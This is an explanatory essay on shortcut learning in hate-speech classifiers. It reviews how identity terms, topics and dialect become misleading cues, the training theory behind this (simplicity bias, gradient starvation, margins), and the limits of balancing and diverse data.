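# Shortcut learning in hate-speech classifiers, and whether checklists and diverse training data fix it

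## What a shortcut is, and what a hate-speech classifier should learn

A hate-speech classifier is a program that labels a text as hateful or not. Websites use classifiers to delete posts or to choose which posts a human moderator should look at first, and researchers use them to estimate how much hate speech is on a platform. Sometimes a classifier flags a harmless sentence only because the sentence names a group. For example, Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, trained a classifier to find toxic comments, and early versions gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the error to the training data, where the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. If toxic comments were as common in the training data as in the test data (9.6%), more than half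 of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. Treating the word as a sign of toxicity therefore helped the classifier label the training comments correctly.

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when the surface cue it relies on no longer goes with the label. A surface cue is a word, a spelling, a dialect marker or some other visible feature of a text that a model can use without taking the text's meaning into account. A surface cue that names a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "women", is an identity term. The two main remedies researchers have proposed are checklists, which are suites of short test cases that probe named behaviours of a classifier, and more diverse training data. Judging either remedy requires some idea of how people build and score classifiers and what they want a classifier to learn.

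### Training, thresholds and two kinds of error

Developers start with a collection of texts that people have labelled as hateful or not. The program gives each text a score, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the texts labelled hateful score higher than the others. Nobody specifies which words should matter, so the program can come to rely on any feature that helps separate the two groups.

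Developers usually check a classifier with a held-out test. They set aside some of the labelled examples at random before training, then count how often the classifier's decisions match the labels on those examples. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced a checklist for hate-speech classifiers, tested BERT this way. BERT is a Google language model that was then close to the best available for the task. The paper used 24,783 tweets that an earlier team had labelled hateful, offensive or neither, and merged the last two labels into "non-hateful". It used 80% of the tweets for training, 10% for tuning the settings and 10% for the final test. Only 5.8% of the tweets were hateful, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right 94% of the time. To keep BERT from learning to do that, the paper gave errors on hateful tweets extra weight in training.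 Balanced accuracy corrects for the same imbalance in scoring by averaging the accuracy on hateful texts and the accuracy on non-hateful texts, so a program that never flags anything gets 50%.

Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold. Röttger and colleagues counted a text as flagged if Perspective API, Jigsaw's public scoring service (active until 31 December 2026), scored it 50% or higher. A lower threshold catches more hate but also flags more harmless text. The effect of a skewed score on people also depends on how a site uses it. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a site that deletes every comment above the threshold, which makes it hard to discuss anything that calls for the word "gay". On a site that reviews high-scoring comments first, the same comments might appear sooner than others.

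The false-positive rate is the share of non-hateful texts that a classifier flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of hateful texts that it misses. Accuracy combines the two kinds of error, so classifiers with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several language models on the same mix of harmful and harmless items, which covered more than hate speech. Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-5.4-mini were both right about 86% of the time, but Qwen2.5-32B flagged 19% of the harmless items and missed 9% of the harmful ones, while gpt-5.4-mini flagged 10% and missed 19%. The false-positive rate also helps in interpreting individual errors. Llama-3.1-8B, a small and by now old open model, flagged 85% of the harmless items, so the fact that it flagged a harmless self-disclosure is weak evidence of the "gay man" error.

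Many current classifiers skip the training step described above. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four large language models a written instruction in September 2026 and asked each for a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a reason. In this approach, labelled examples are used only for testing. Such a model can still take shortcuts, but they would come mostly from its earlier, general training, on data that outsiders can rarely inspect.

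### What counts as hateful

Hate-speech labels depend on the definition used. Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one. Their protected characteristics are age, disability, gender identity, family status, pregnancy, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation, which broadly matches British, American and European Union equality law. "I hate immigrants" is hate speech under this definition. "I love immigrants" is not, because it contains no abuse, and neither is "You make me sick", said to one person, because it involves no group.

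A list of forbidden words can check neither condition, and it also misses hate that avoids those words. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, quotes a sentence that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. The sentence is plainly racist, but it contains no slur and names no group.

Toxicity is broader than hate speech. The people who labelled Jigsaw's data looked for any "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make you leave a discussion", whoever its target was. But *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) uses "toxic" only for vulgar or profane language, whether or not it is hateful. Many datasets also have an "offensive" label for insults and swearing that do not attack anyone as a member of a group.

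Offensive posts matter to the study of shortcuts because they outnumber hateful ones, so a classifier that treats swearing as a sign of hate will wrongly flag many posts. For *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), annotators labeled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022. On average 0.7% were hateful, and offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common, depending on the language. Of the 50 tweets that the best available classifier scored as most hateful in each language or country, about a third were offensive but not hateful.

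People disagree about what counts as hate speech. Annotators of HateXplain, an English dataset with the labels hateful, offensive and normal, disagreed on 48.7% of its 15,383 training posts (*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, 2026). On 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, they were split only between "hateful" and "offensive". Datasets also differ on which groups count as targets. The HateDay annotators marked "Greens are vermin" as hateful because they accepted political groups as targets. HateCheck does not have that category, and it labels a sentence that calls artists parasites as non-hateful. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) compares the definitions behind four English datasets and finds that one has no stated rule for people who quote or reject hateful language. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of their tests because the staff they interviewed at anti-hate organisations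 considered it a matter of value judgement.

There is less disagreement about vocabulary. The definitions that *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) collects, from 2012 onwards, define hate speech by hostility towards people because of a group characteristic and do not mention particular words. One dataset definition that *SMARTER* (2025) reprints explicitly makes hatefulness depend on context rather than on the presence of certain words. So a classifier that flags "I am a gay man" is wrong under all of these definitions.

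Other apparent errors reflect a difference in how hate speech is defined, which fixing shortcuts would not remove. Wang and Song found that their four models failed together on HateCheck cases 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. These shared failures clustered on abuse of individuals, which the models tended to classify as hateful and HateCheck does not.

### Rules that pass the test, and the rule people wanted

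In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules fit only the training examples. A classifier that memorised every training comment would score perfectly on those comments but fail on new ones from the same source. This is overfitting, and a held-out test catches it. A shortcut passes the held-out test but fails on data collected differently. The intended rule, the one people had in mind when they set the task, passes both tests.

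Their demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple neural network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were and not what they looked like. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. Shape, position and pixel count all give the right answers on those pictures, so testing a network on them can't reveal which rule it follows. An out-of-distribution test can reveal this because it uses data gathered differently, in which cues and labels may be related differently.

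The same paper describes a medical case that is closer to content moderation. A classifier detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

People decide that shape is the correct basis for sorting the star pictures, because nothing in the pictures establishes it. For hate speech, that judgement is the contested definition just described. Geirhos and colleagues add that nobody can formally write out the intended rule for complex problems, which is why developers use examples at all.

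### Right 80% of the time, then wrong 98% of the time

A classifier's held-out score can differ greatly from its performance in use. Suppose a term occurs in 200 training comments, 160 of them hateful, and a classifier learns to flag every comment that contains it. This rule is right for 80% of those comments, and for about the same share of held-out comments with the term, since they come from the same dataset. But on a platform where 1,000 posts contain the term and 20 of them are hateful, the classifier would flag all 1,000, 980 of them (98%) wrongly. The correlation in the training data would not by itself prove that the classifier had learned this rule. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, treat a cue's link with the label in the data and a model's reliance on that cue as separate questions.

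The classifier did not change between the test and the platform. On texts that contain the term, a rule that always flags is right exactly as often as such texts are hateful:

accuracy of the rule = P(hateful | term)

Developers split the collection at random, so this probability is the same, apart from chance, in the training and held-out data. On the platform it is 0.02. A held-out test a hundred times larger would measure the 80% more precisely, but no sample from the collection can measure how people use the term elsewhere.

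We can compare the shortcut with a classifier that relies on the comments' meaning but misclassifies 5% of the hateful comments and 5% of the harmless ones, regardless of their source.

| Texts with the term | Total | Hateful | Errors if every occurrence is flagged | Errors at 5% in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 200 | 160 | 40 (20%) | 10 (5%) |
| Held-out split | 100 | 80 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) |
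| Platform | 1,000 | 20 | 980 (98%) | 50 (5%) |

On the platform, the better classifier flags 68 posts, and 49 of them are harmless. When hate is rare, most of the posts a decent classifier flags can be harmless, even if it hasn't learned a shortcut.

Tonneau and colleagues tested classifiers that were publicly available in August 2024 and measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks hateful texts above other texts. The mean was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on their random sample of tweets. But a random ranking would score roughly the share of hateful texts in the test, which is about 69% for the English HateCheck and under 1% for a typical day on Twitter. Part of the drop is therefore due to how rare hate is on Twitter, and the size of the drop alone does not show how much of the rest comes from shortcuts.

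In the invented case, scoring the held-out comments with the term separately would have revealed the rule. Of those 100 comments, 20 were harmless, and the classifier flagged all of them, a false-positive rate of 100%, the same as on the platform. But in a held-out set of 10,000 comments, those 20 errors lower accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, and few people would look for them. A good overall score hid the problem in Jigsaw's classifier too. Given one toxic and one non-toxic comment from the general held-out set, the classifier ranked the toxic one higher about 96% of the time.

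Dixon and colleagues exposed the problem by computing error rates separately for each identity term, on artificial sentences built around the terms, and adding up the gaps between these rates and the overall rate:

false-positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false-positive rate on all the sentences, and FPRₜ is the rate on sentences with term t. The sum is zero when the classifier raises false alarms equally often whichever group a sentence names. It covers only the terms that people chose to list, and the Jigsaw team began with 51.

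### What would count as a fix

A better held-out score is therefore not enough to show that a classifier is free of a shortcut. The classifier must decide correctly both when harmless texts contain the cue and when hateful texts lack it. One that has only become less likely to flag texts containing the word "gay" will accept "I am a gay man" but also miss many attacks on gay men. It has traded false positives for false negatives, which a higher threshold would have done more simply. Anyone who claims to have removed a shortcut has to report both error rates for each group.

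A classifier also has to decide correctly when a post contains cues that nobody listed. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that had learned from past decisions to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the names of all-women colleges. Similarly, a hate-speech classifier whose developers have stopped it from relying on fifty identity terms could still rely on spelling, dialect or topic.

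This part of the criterion is hard to check because nobody can write a test for a cue they have not thought of. The closest substitute is to test the classifier on data that other people collected in a different way, with labels that follow the same definition of hate. If its error rates jump on such data, some cue has probably failed, even if nobody knows which. Steady error rates are better evidence of a fix than good results on the terms the developers set out to repair, but another dataset may still contain a cue that this one lacked.

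## Why training favours surface cues: the theory

Labelled comments usually contain more than one feature that correlates with the label. If most comments with the word "gay" are toxic, a classifier can lower its error by learning the word, learning to recognise hostility, or both. The theory of shortcut learning is an attempt to explain why classifiers so often rely mainly on the word, and how far different data could change that.

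Most of this theory concerns classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so it is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the classifier's weights, its internal numbers, in the direction that lowers this error fastest. Each example's pull on the classifier's score equals one minus the probability given to the correct label. A comment that the classifier gets right with 99% confidence therefore has one-fiftieth the pull of one on which it is undecided.

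### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that separates the labels, a tendency known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines one feature as simpler than another if separating the two classes with it takes fewer straight cuts. One cut is enough if all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, but it takes four if positive and negative examples alternate in five bands along a line.

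They then built datasets in which one simple feature and many banded features each predicted the label perfectly. Networks of several designs used only the simple feature. Shuffling the values of all the banded features left the networks' answers unchanged, while shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were large enough and had enough data to learn the banded ones. The same happened with pictures that showed a handwritten zero above a car or a handwritten one above a truck. A network trained on the vehicles alone got 95.4% right, but networks trained on the full pictures did not use the vehicles.

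The bias persisted even when the simple feature could be right at most 95% of the time and the banded features were always right. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. Those errors would show up in a held-out test, but a developer might well be satisfied with 95%.

Shah and colleagues also proved that the bias occurs in a network with one hidden layer that starts from small random weights, on data with one simple feature, one three-band feature and a lot of noise. They present their wider claims as conjectures, including that the shortcuts in real datasets are simple features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". They supply one, but only for networks with one hidden layer.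 Theorists are still working on small cases like these. For example, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) is about a problem in which the intended rule depends on a combination of inputs.

In text, the presence of a word is about as simple as a feature can be, while an attack on people for belonging to a group usually depends on several words together. Simplicity bias therefore predicts that a classifier trained from scratch will learn identity terms and slurs first. The prediction is less certain for a fine-tuned language model, which developers train on a large amount of general text before training it on labelled comments. After this pre-training, the model may already represent hostility in a form that is easy to use. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) cites work by Hermann and colleagues (2024) which found that a model's use of a feature depends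 on how reliably the feature indicates the label and how easily the model can extract it from the input. Pre-training changes how easily a model can extract a feature, so counting cuts in the raw input may be the wrong measure of simplicity for these models.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines the strength of a feature and its reliability in one condition for a linear model, which just adds up its inputs after multiplying each by a weight. The shortcut dominates when

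βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀

Here βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the shortcut and intended features, and α is the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. The two sides of the formula are the initial pulls on the two features' weights. To dominate, the shortcut has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the intended feature if it agrees with the label 90% of the time, and more than five times as strong if it agrees 60% of the time. In simulations on artificial data, the model's behaviour changed where the formula predicted. If something similar holds for text, developers could weaken a shortcut either by breaking its link with the label or by starting from a model that represents meaning more clearly.

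The source of the bias is also unsettled. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an argument that it comes from the way networks are built, because even networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. If so, changing the training procedure alone might not remove it.

### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias explains what a network learns early, but not why it fails to learn a better feature later. One proposed reason is that the first feature reduces the training error so much that little signal remains for learning others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation after finding that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed a fuller theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

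In the invented dataset of 200 comments containing a term, 160 are hateful. The classifier starts by giving each comment a 50% chance of being hateful, so each one pulls with a strength of 0.5. Once the classifier has learned to give comments with the term an 80% chance of being hateful, each hateful comment pulls with a strength of only 0.2. Those comments also contain the hostile phrasing that the classifier was supposed to learn, and their pull towards learning it is now less than half as strong. If 99% of the comments with the term had been hateful, the pull of each hateful comment would have dropped to 0.01, and the classifier would have learned almost nothing more from them.

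Pezeshki and colleagues state this as a property of the trained network. Write S₁ for the strength of the stronger feature and R₂ for the network's final response to the weaker one. Starvation occurs when

dR₂/d(S₁²) < 0

Making the stronger feature stronger reduces the network's use of the weaker one. The proof covers two classes and two features that occur in the same examples, in networks so wide that their output is approximately a linear function of their weights. A fine-tuned language model has far more than two interacting features, and nobody has shown that the theorem applies to it. But the arithmetic of the error signal applies to any classifier trained with cross-entropy.

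Their remedy is a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the classifier from becoming so confident that it stops learning from its examples. They tested it on coloured images of digits, training a network to tell low digits from high ones. Colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty. A network given the images in grey reached 73.0%, close to the maximum of 75% that was possible with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. The researchers used the test data to help choose the settings, so these figures are optimistic. When they gave the penalised network colour without digits, they found that it had learned the colour cue too, and that it did better because it had also learned the shapes. A hate-speech classifier might improve in the same way, by learning about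 hostility while still reacting to identity terms.

The drop in the error signal can also help the classifier. In the example, the 40 harmless comments that contain the term began with a combined pull of 20, against 80 for the hateful ones. After the classifier has learned the term, each harmless comment pulls with a strength of 0.8, and the two groups pull equally, at 32 each. *When Data Imbalance Helps* argues that once a model has fully learned a shortcut, the examples that contradict it make up a larger share of the error signal, which can eventually be enough to overcome simplicity bias in capable models. The same arithmetic can therefore predict either lasting reliance on a cue or a late recovery, depending on what the classifier learns from the exceptions.

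### A shortcut when the intended feature is perfect

A classifier can also fit the exceptions to the shortcut by memorising them. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can happen even when the intended feature is as simple as the shortcut and predicts every label correctly.

Each of their artificial examples consists of 300 numbers. One number is the label itself, +1 or −1. Another is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples and is ten times as large. The other 298 are random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The classifier got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples. A classifier that used only the number that equals the label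 would have scored 100% on both. The test score was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data.

The explanation depends on the margin, which is the classifier's score multiplied by the correct label (+1 or -1). A positive margin means a right answer, and a larger one means more confidence. When a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, cross-entropy training gradually moves its weights towards the max-margin solution, apart from their overall scale. This solution is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

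Suppose the shortcut is wrong for only ten training examples and each example has 10,000 noise numbers. Relying on the intended feature takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. The shortcut is ten times as large, so it needs a weight of only 0.1, whose square is 0.01. That leaves the ten exceptions with a margin of −1. But with so many noise numbers, each exception has a nearly unique pattern, and tiny weights matched to those patterns can raise the ten margins to 1 while barely affecting the other examples. Those weights add about 0.004 to the sum. Allowing for chance overlaps, the total is roughly 0.02, far less than 1, so training moves towards the shortcut and memorises the exceptions.

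In the original experiment, the classifier was right on about 90% of new examples that fitted the shortcut and about 30% of new exceptions. A hate-speech classifier could similarly learn to recognise each harmless training comment that contains "gay" by a rare word or an odd spelling. It would then label all of those comments correctly but still flag a new harmless comment that contains "gay".

The proof covers linear classifiers with a large shortcut feature, many noise features, and exceptions that make up less than a tenth of the training data. It also describes the end point of long training, but developers usually fine-tune language models for only a few passes through the data, which may leave a classifier well short of that point. Training settings matter too. When Puli and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise hair colour in photographs, varying only the learning rate (the size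 of each adjustment) and a setting that keeps weights small changed accuracy on the worst group by more than 20 percentage points. They suggest that large values of both stop the margins from growing apart. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also links large learning rates to less reliance on shortcuts.

The theorem also assumes that some feature determines the label, which is harder to defend for hate speech. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous labels may rule this out for online comments. When annotators disagree on nearly half of the posts, as they did in HateXplain, no feature of the text can predict every label. An identity term may then carry extra information about how annotators will decide, and a classifier would use it even if training had no bias towards shortcuts.

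Puli and colleagues tested their theory on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not and marked for mentions of eight identities. This is the most direct evidence here that the theory matters for text. They replaced cross-entropy with losses that discourage margins above a chosen level, so that a classifier gains nothing from being extremely confident on comments that fit the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and identity the model handles worst, rose from 60.1% with ordinary training to between 67.8% and 69.9%. These figures are averages of two runs, with settings chosen using the identity markings. When the researchers chose settings without the markings, the gain was smaller, from 60.7% to between 65.6% and 67.8%. The loss function therefore contributes to the problem, but changing it left the classifier wrong on about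 three in ten comments in the worst group.

The theorem also suggests that how developers balance their data matters. Giving the exceptions extra weight leads a linear classifier to the same max-margin solution it would reach without the weighting. Discarding some of the examples that fit the shortcut leads to a different solution, which may rely less on the shortcut, but the classifier then has less data and overfits more easily.

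### More data with the same bias

All three mechanisms start from data in which a cue correlates with the label. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) explain why collecting more comments by the same method fails to weaken that correlation. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature, on its own, helps predict the label. If the two labels are equally common, half of the texts containing any given word should be hateful, because meaning comes from how words combine. They argue that all language understanding tasks should meet this standard, and that any correlation between a single word and the label in a dataset is therefore spurious.

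People who assemble a dataset rarely meet it. Gardner and colleagues model their bias as throwing examples away: someone draws texts from an unbiased pool and, whenever a harmless text contains a certain word, rejects it with probability r. The share of hateful texts among those with the word is then

p = 1/(2 − r)

If the collector rejects a third of the harmless texts, p is 60%. This share does not depend on the number of texts, so a dataset ten times larger will have the same 60%. To decide whether such a share could be due to chance, they use a z-statistic, which measures the distance from 50% in standard errors:

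z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

With n = 100 texts that contain the word, z is 0.1/0.05 = 2. With n = 1,000, it is about 6.3. In a dataset with a vocabulary of 28,000 words, some words will reach z = 2 by chance, and the strict test that Gardner and colleagues use sets the cut-off at about 5. That test would flag the cue in the large dataset but not in the small one. More data makes the cue easier for both a statistician and a training procedure to detect, but it doesn't make the cue less misleading.

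Hate-speech datasets are seldom evenly split, so the share of hateful texts among those containing a word has to be compared with the share in the whole dataset. In the HateCheck paper's training tweets, that overall share was 5.8%. A word whose tweets were 20% hateful would reach z ≈ 6.1 with only 100 occurrences, even though most tweets containing it were harmless.

To test whether models use such correlations, Gardner and colleagues used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They gave a fine-tuned ALBERT, a small language model of BERT's generation, single words with no other text. Words with high z-statistics for a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with words with low ones. The gap was only 2 points for a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, a similar dataset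 about a hundredth of the size. This is weak support for the argument about dataset size, because the model and the data both changed. Single words are also unnatural inputs, and a model may treat the same words differently within a sentence.

In theory, more varied annotators help if their biases differ, because one person's rejections then offset another's. They do not help with biases that all annotators share, such as those from society at large or from their common instructions. The value of diverse data therefore depends on whether its sources have different biases, which is hard to judge from the number of sources alone.

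### What balancing can remove, and what it should

One way to remove surface cues is to balance the data until every word is equally common in hateful and harmless texts, after allowing for the overall rate of hateful texts. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this removes too few of them. In their example training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorise the pairs, and then it will classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

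Balancing pairs as well would only move the problem to groups of three words. If developers balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, every text would appear equally often under both labels, leaving a classifier nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes all misleading cues and keeps enough signal. They still consider balancing useful for reducing some of those cues, but object to the hope that it can remove them all.

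Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that removing them all is desirable. Readers rely on the usual meanings of words when there is little context, and a model without such defaults would do poorly on short texts. For example, a slur in a two-word post is more likely to be an insult than a quotation, but a classifier that had learned no association with the slur would have to guess. In such cases, they prefer models that decline to answer or ask for more context. A moderation service could send these posts to a human, but it would need enough moderators to handle them.

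Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, questions whether single-word correlations are the right target. Suppose restaurant reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive reviews. Both words might have p = 60% and the same z-statistic. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Eisenstein wants developers to remove correlations like the one with "pizza", where changing the word leaves the correct label unchanged. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowledge of the task as well as word counts.

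Identity terms do not fit either category. Changing "gay" to "tall" in "I am a gay man" leaves the sentence harmless, but changing "immigrants" to "artists" in "I hate immigrants" means the sentence is no longer hate speech under HateCheck's definition. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like these, which mislead a model but also help determine the correct label, are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones. It would be wrong to require that such a feature carry no information, or that changing it never matter. This is a reason not to simply make a hate-speech classifier ignore identity terms, because it must detect whether a text is about a protected group.

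*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that simplicity bias can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples may be harder for a model to learn than another's.

### Equal scores, different classifiers

Even with a fixed dataset, developers do not know which rule a classifier will learn. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on a held-out test but follow different rules. Which classifier it produces can then depend on the random seed, a number that fixes details such as the starting weights.

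In the invented held-out set of 10,000 comments, the classifier that always flags the term makes only 15 more errors than the one that relies on meaning, if they do equally well on the rest. A developer comparing several training runs could easily attribute that difference to chance and choose the wrong classifier.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, in which a classifier that follows the intended rule could score just as well on held-out data, from cases in which the shortcut improves the score. One of their examples of the second is a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The doctors may have known things that the picture did not show, so the best possible score on that data required using the ink. Labels can create the same problem in hate-speech detection. If annotators judge a dialect more harshly whatever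 the writer means, a classifier that penalises the dialect will score better on their labels, and developers have to change the labels or the data to fix it. When the problem is only underspecification, developers need some way to select a classifier that follows the intended rule.

Training the same classifier several times with different random seeds can help show whether the data force the model to use a cue or the training procedure is underspecified. If the data force it, every copy should show much the same fault. If the procedure is underspecified, the copies will perform similarly on the held-out test but differ on tests of particular behaviours. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in each area they studied, including image recognition, medical records and language. They recommend testing explicitly for any behaviour that a held-out score does not guarantee, and their results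 suggest that a classifier can meet such requirements without losing held-out accuracy. A good result for one copy of a hate-speech classifier may therefore not hold for the next, even with the same code and training comments.

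## How cues get into the training data: studies of corpora

The theory assumes a correlation between a cue and the label. To find out where such correlations come from, researchers study corpora (collections of texts) and how people made them. A harmless word or spelling can become correlated with the label when a team chooses which posts to collect, when annotators label them, or when someone writes examples on request.

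### Searching for rare posts

Only about 0.7% of the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues sampled at random were hateful, so a team that wanted 1,000 hateful tweets would need to label about 143,000 chosen at random. Most teams instead search for posts that contain certain words or concern certain topics. Waseem and Hovy did this in 2016 for what became one of the field's most popular datasets. According to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), they found about 130,000 tweets that matched their search words and labelled 16,914 of them as racist, sexist or neither.

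Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, became suspicious of this dataset because classifiers did too well on it. Fewer than half of its abusive tweets contained a word from a list of abusive words, so the abuse should have been hard to detect. But a simple classifier scored 80.5 on it, against 71.8 and 70.4 on two other datasets that teams had collected by topic. (The score is F1, which is high when a classifier finds most of the abusive posts and flags few others. Here it is an average over the abusive and non-abusive classes.)

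The four words most strongly associated with abuse in the dataset were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". This was because many of the tweets discussed women in sport, especially whether women should commentate on football. Many of those tweets were sexist, and the dataset had few other tweets about sport. In another Twitter dataset, drawn almost at random, the top ten words were insults, slurs and swear words.

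Wiegand and colleagues then ran a classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy data on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, though at most 5% were, because it had learned a shortcut. When they removed 25 topic words from the dataset and trained and tested the classifier again, its score dropped from 80.5 to 74.7. When they removed the 17 search words instead, it dropped to 76.3. They chose the 25 topic words by hand from the 100 words most strongly associated with abuse, so other misleading words probably remained.

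In the same dataset, one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and two others wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could therefore learn one person's favourite phrases and topics as signs of racism. A random split would not expose this, because it puts tweets by the same person in both the training and the test data. Two other teams had built classifiers that used information about the author as well as the text, and tested them only on this dataset. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author, but they did not measure how much this would lower the scores; the drops they report come from removing words.

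Testing a classifier on other datasets gives a rough idea of the combined effect of topics, authors and other differences between datasets. The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy data scored between 53.0 and 61.7 on five other datasets. One trained on the nearly random Twitter sample scored 87.3 on its own data and 84.7 on Wikipedia comments, but only 61 to 66 on the three datasets collected by topic. Some of these drops must come from differences in websites and definitions of abuse rather than from sampling.

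Search words can also become signs that a text is harmless. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined a dataset whose makers had started from 1,000 terms in HateBase, an online list of hate-speech vocabulary. The list includes "bird", "charlie" and "yankees", which people mostly use innocently. A simple classifier trained on the data learned to treat these words as evidence against hate speech. It would then be more likely to miss a hateful post that contained one of them.

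The choice of topics also affects which targets a classifier learns about. Tonneau and colleagues compared the groups that existing datasets concentrate on with the groups attacked in random samples of Twitter posts. In two-thirds of the twelve languages and countries, hatred of political groups was more common on Twitter than in the datasets. Classifiers performed better where the two sets of targets matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76), but performance did not correlate significantly with the amount of labelled data. Twelve cases are too few to establish the cause, but the result fits the theoretical argument that more data from a biased source does little to remove the bias.

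### Labels that follow a dialect

Annotators can introduce a cue even if the posts are chosen fairly. Sap and colleagues studied this for African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. It is common among Black Americans, though many do not use it or use it only in some settings. The study used a detector that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in this dialect. The detector's makers trained it on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with census data on race.

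The first dataset they studied was the one built from HateBase terms, on which Röttger and colleagues later trained BERT. The estimated probability that a tweet was written in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" and at −0.41 with the label for tweets that were neither offensive nor hateful. In a second dataset of about 100,000 tweets, that probability correlated at 0.35 with the label "abusive".

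The correlations with the hate labels were much weaker, at −0.06 in the first dataset and 0.14 in the second. The second figure fell to 0.05 when the researchers left out tweets containing either of two spellings of a reclaimed slur. The dialect would therefore be a less useful cue for a classifier trained only to separate hate from everything else than for one trained to detect offensive language. But many moderation tools detect toxicity, which is closer to the "offensive" label.

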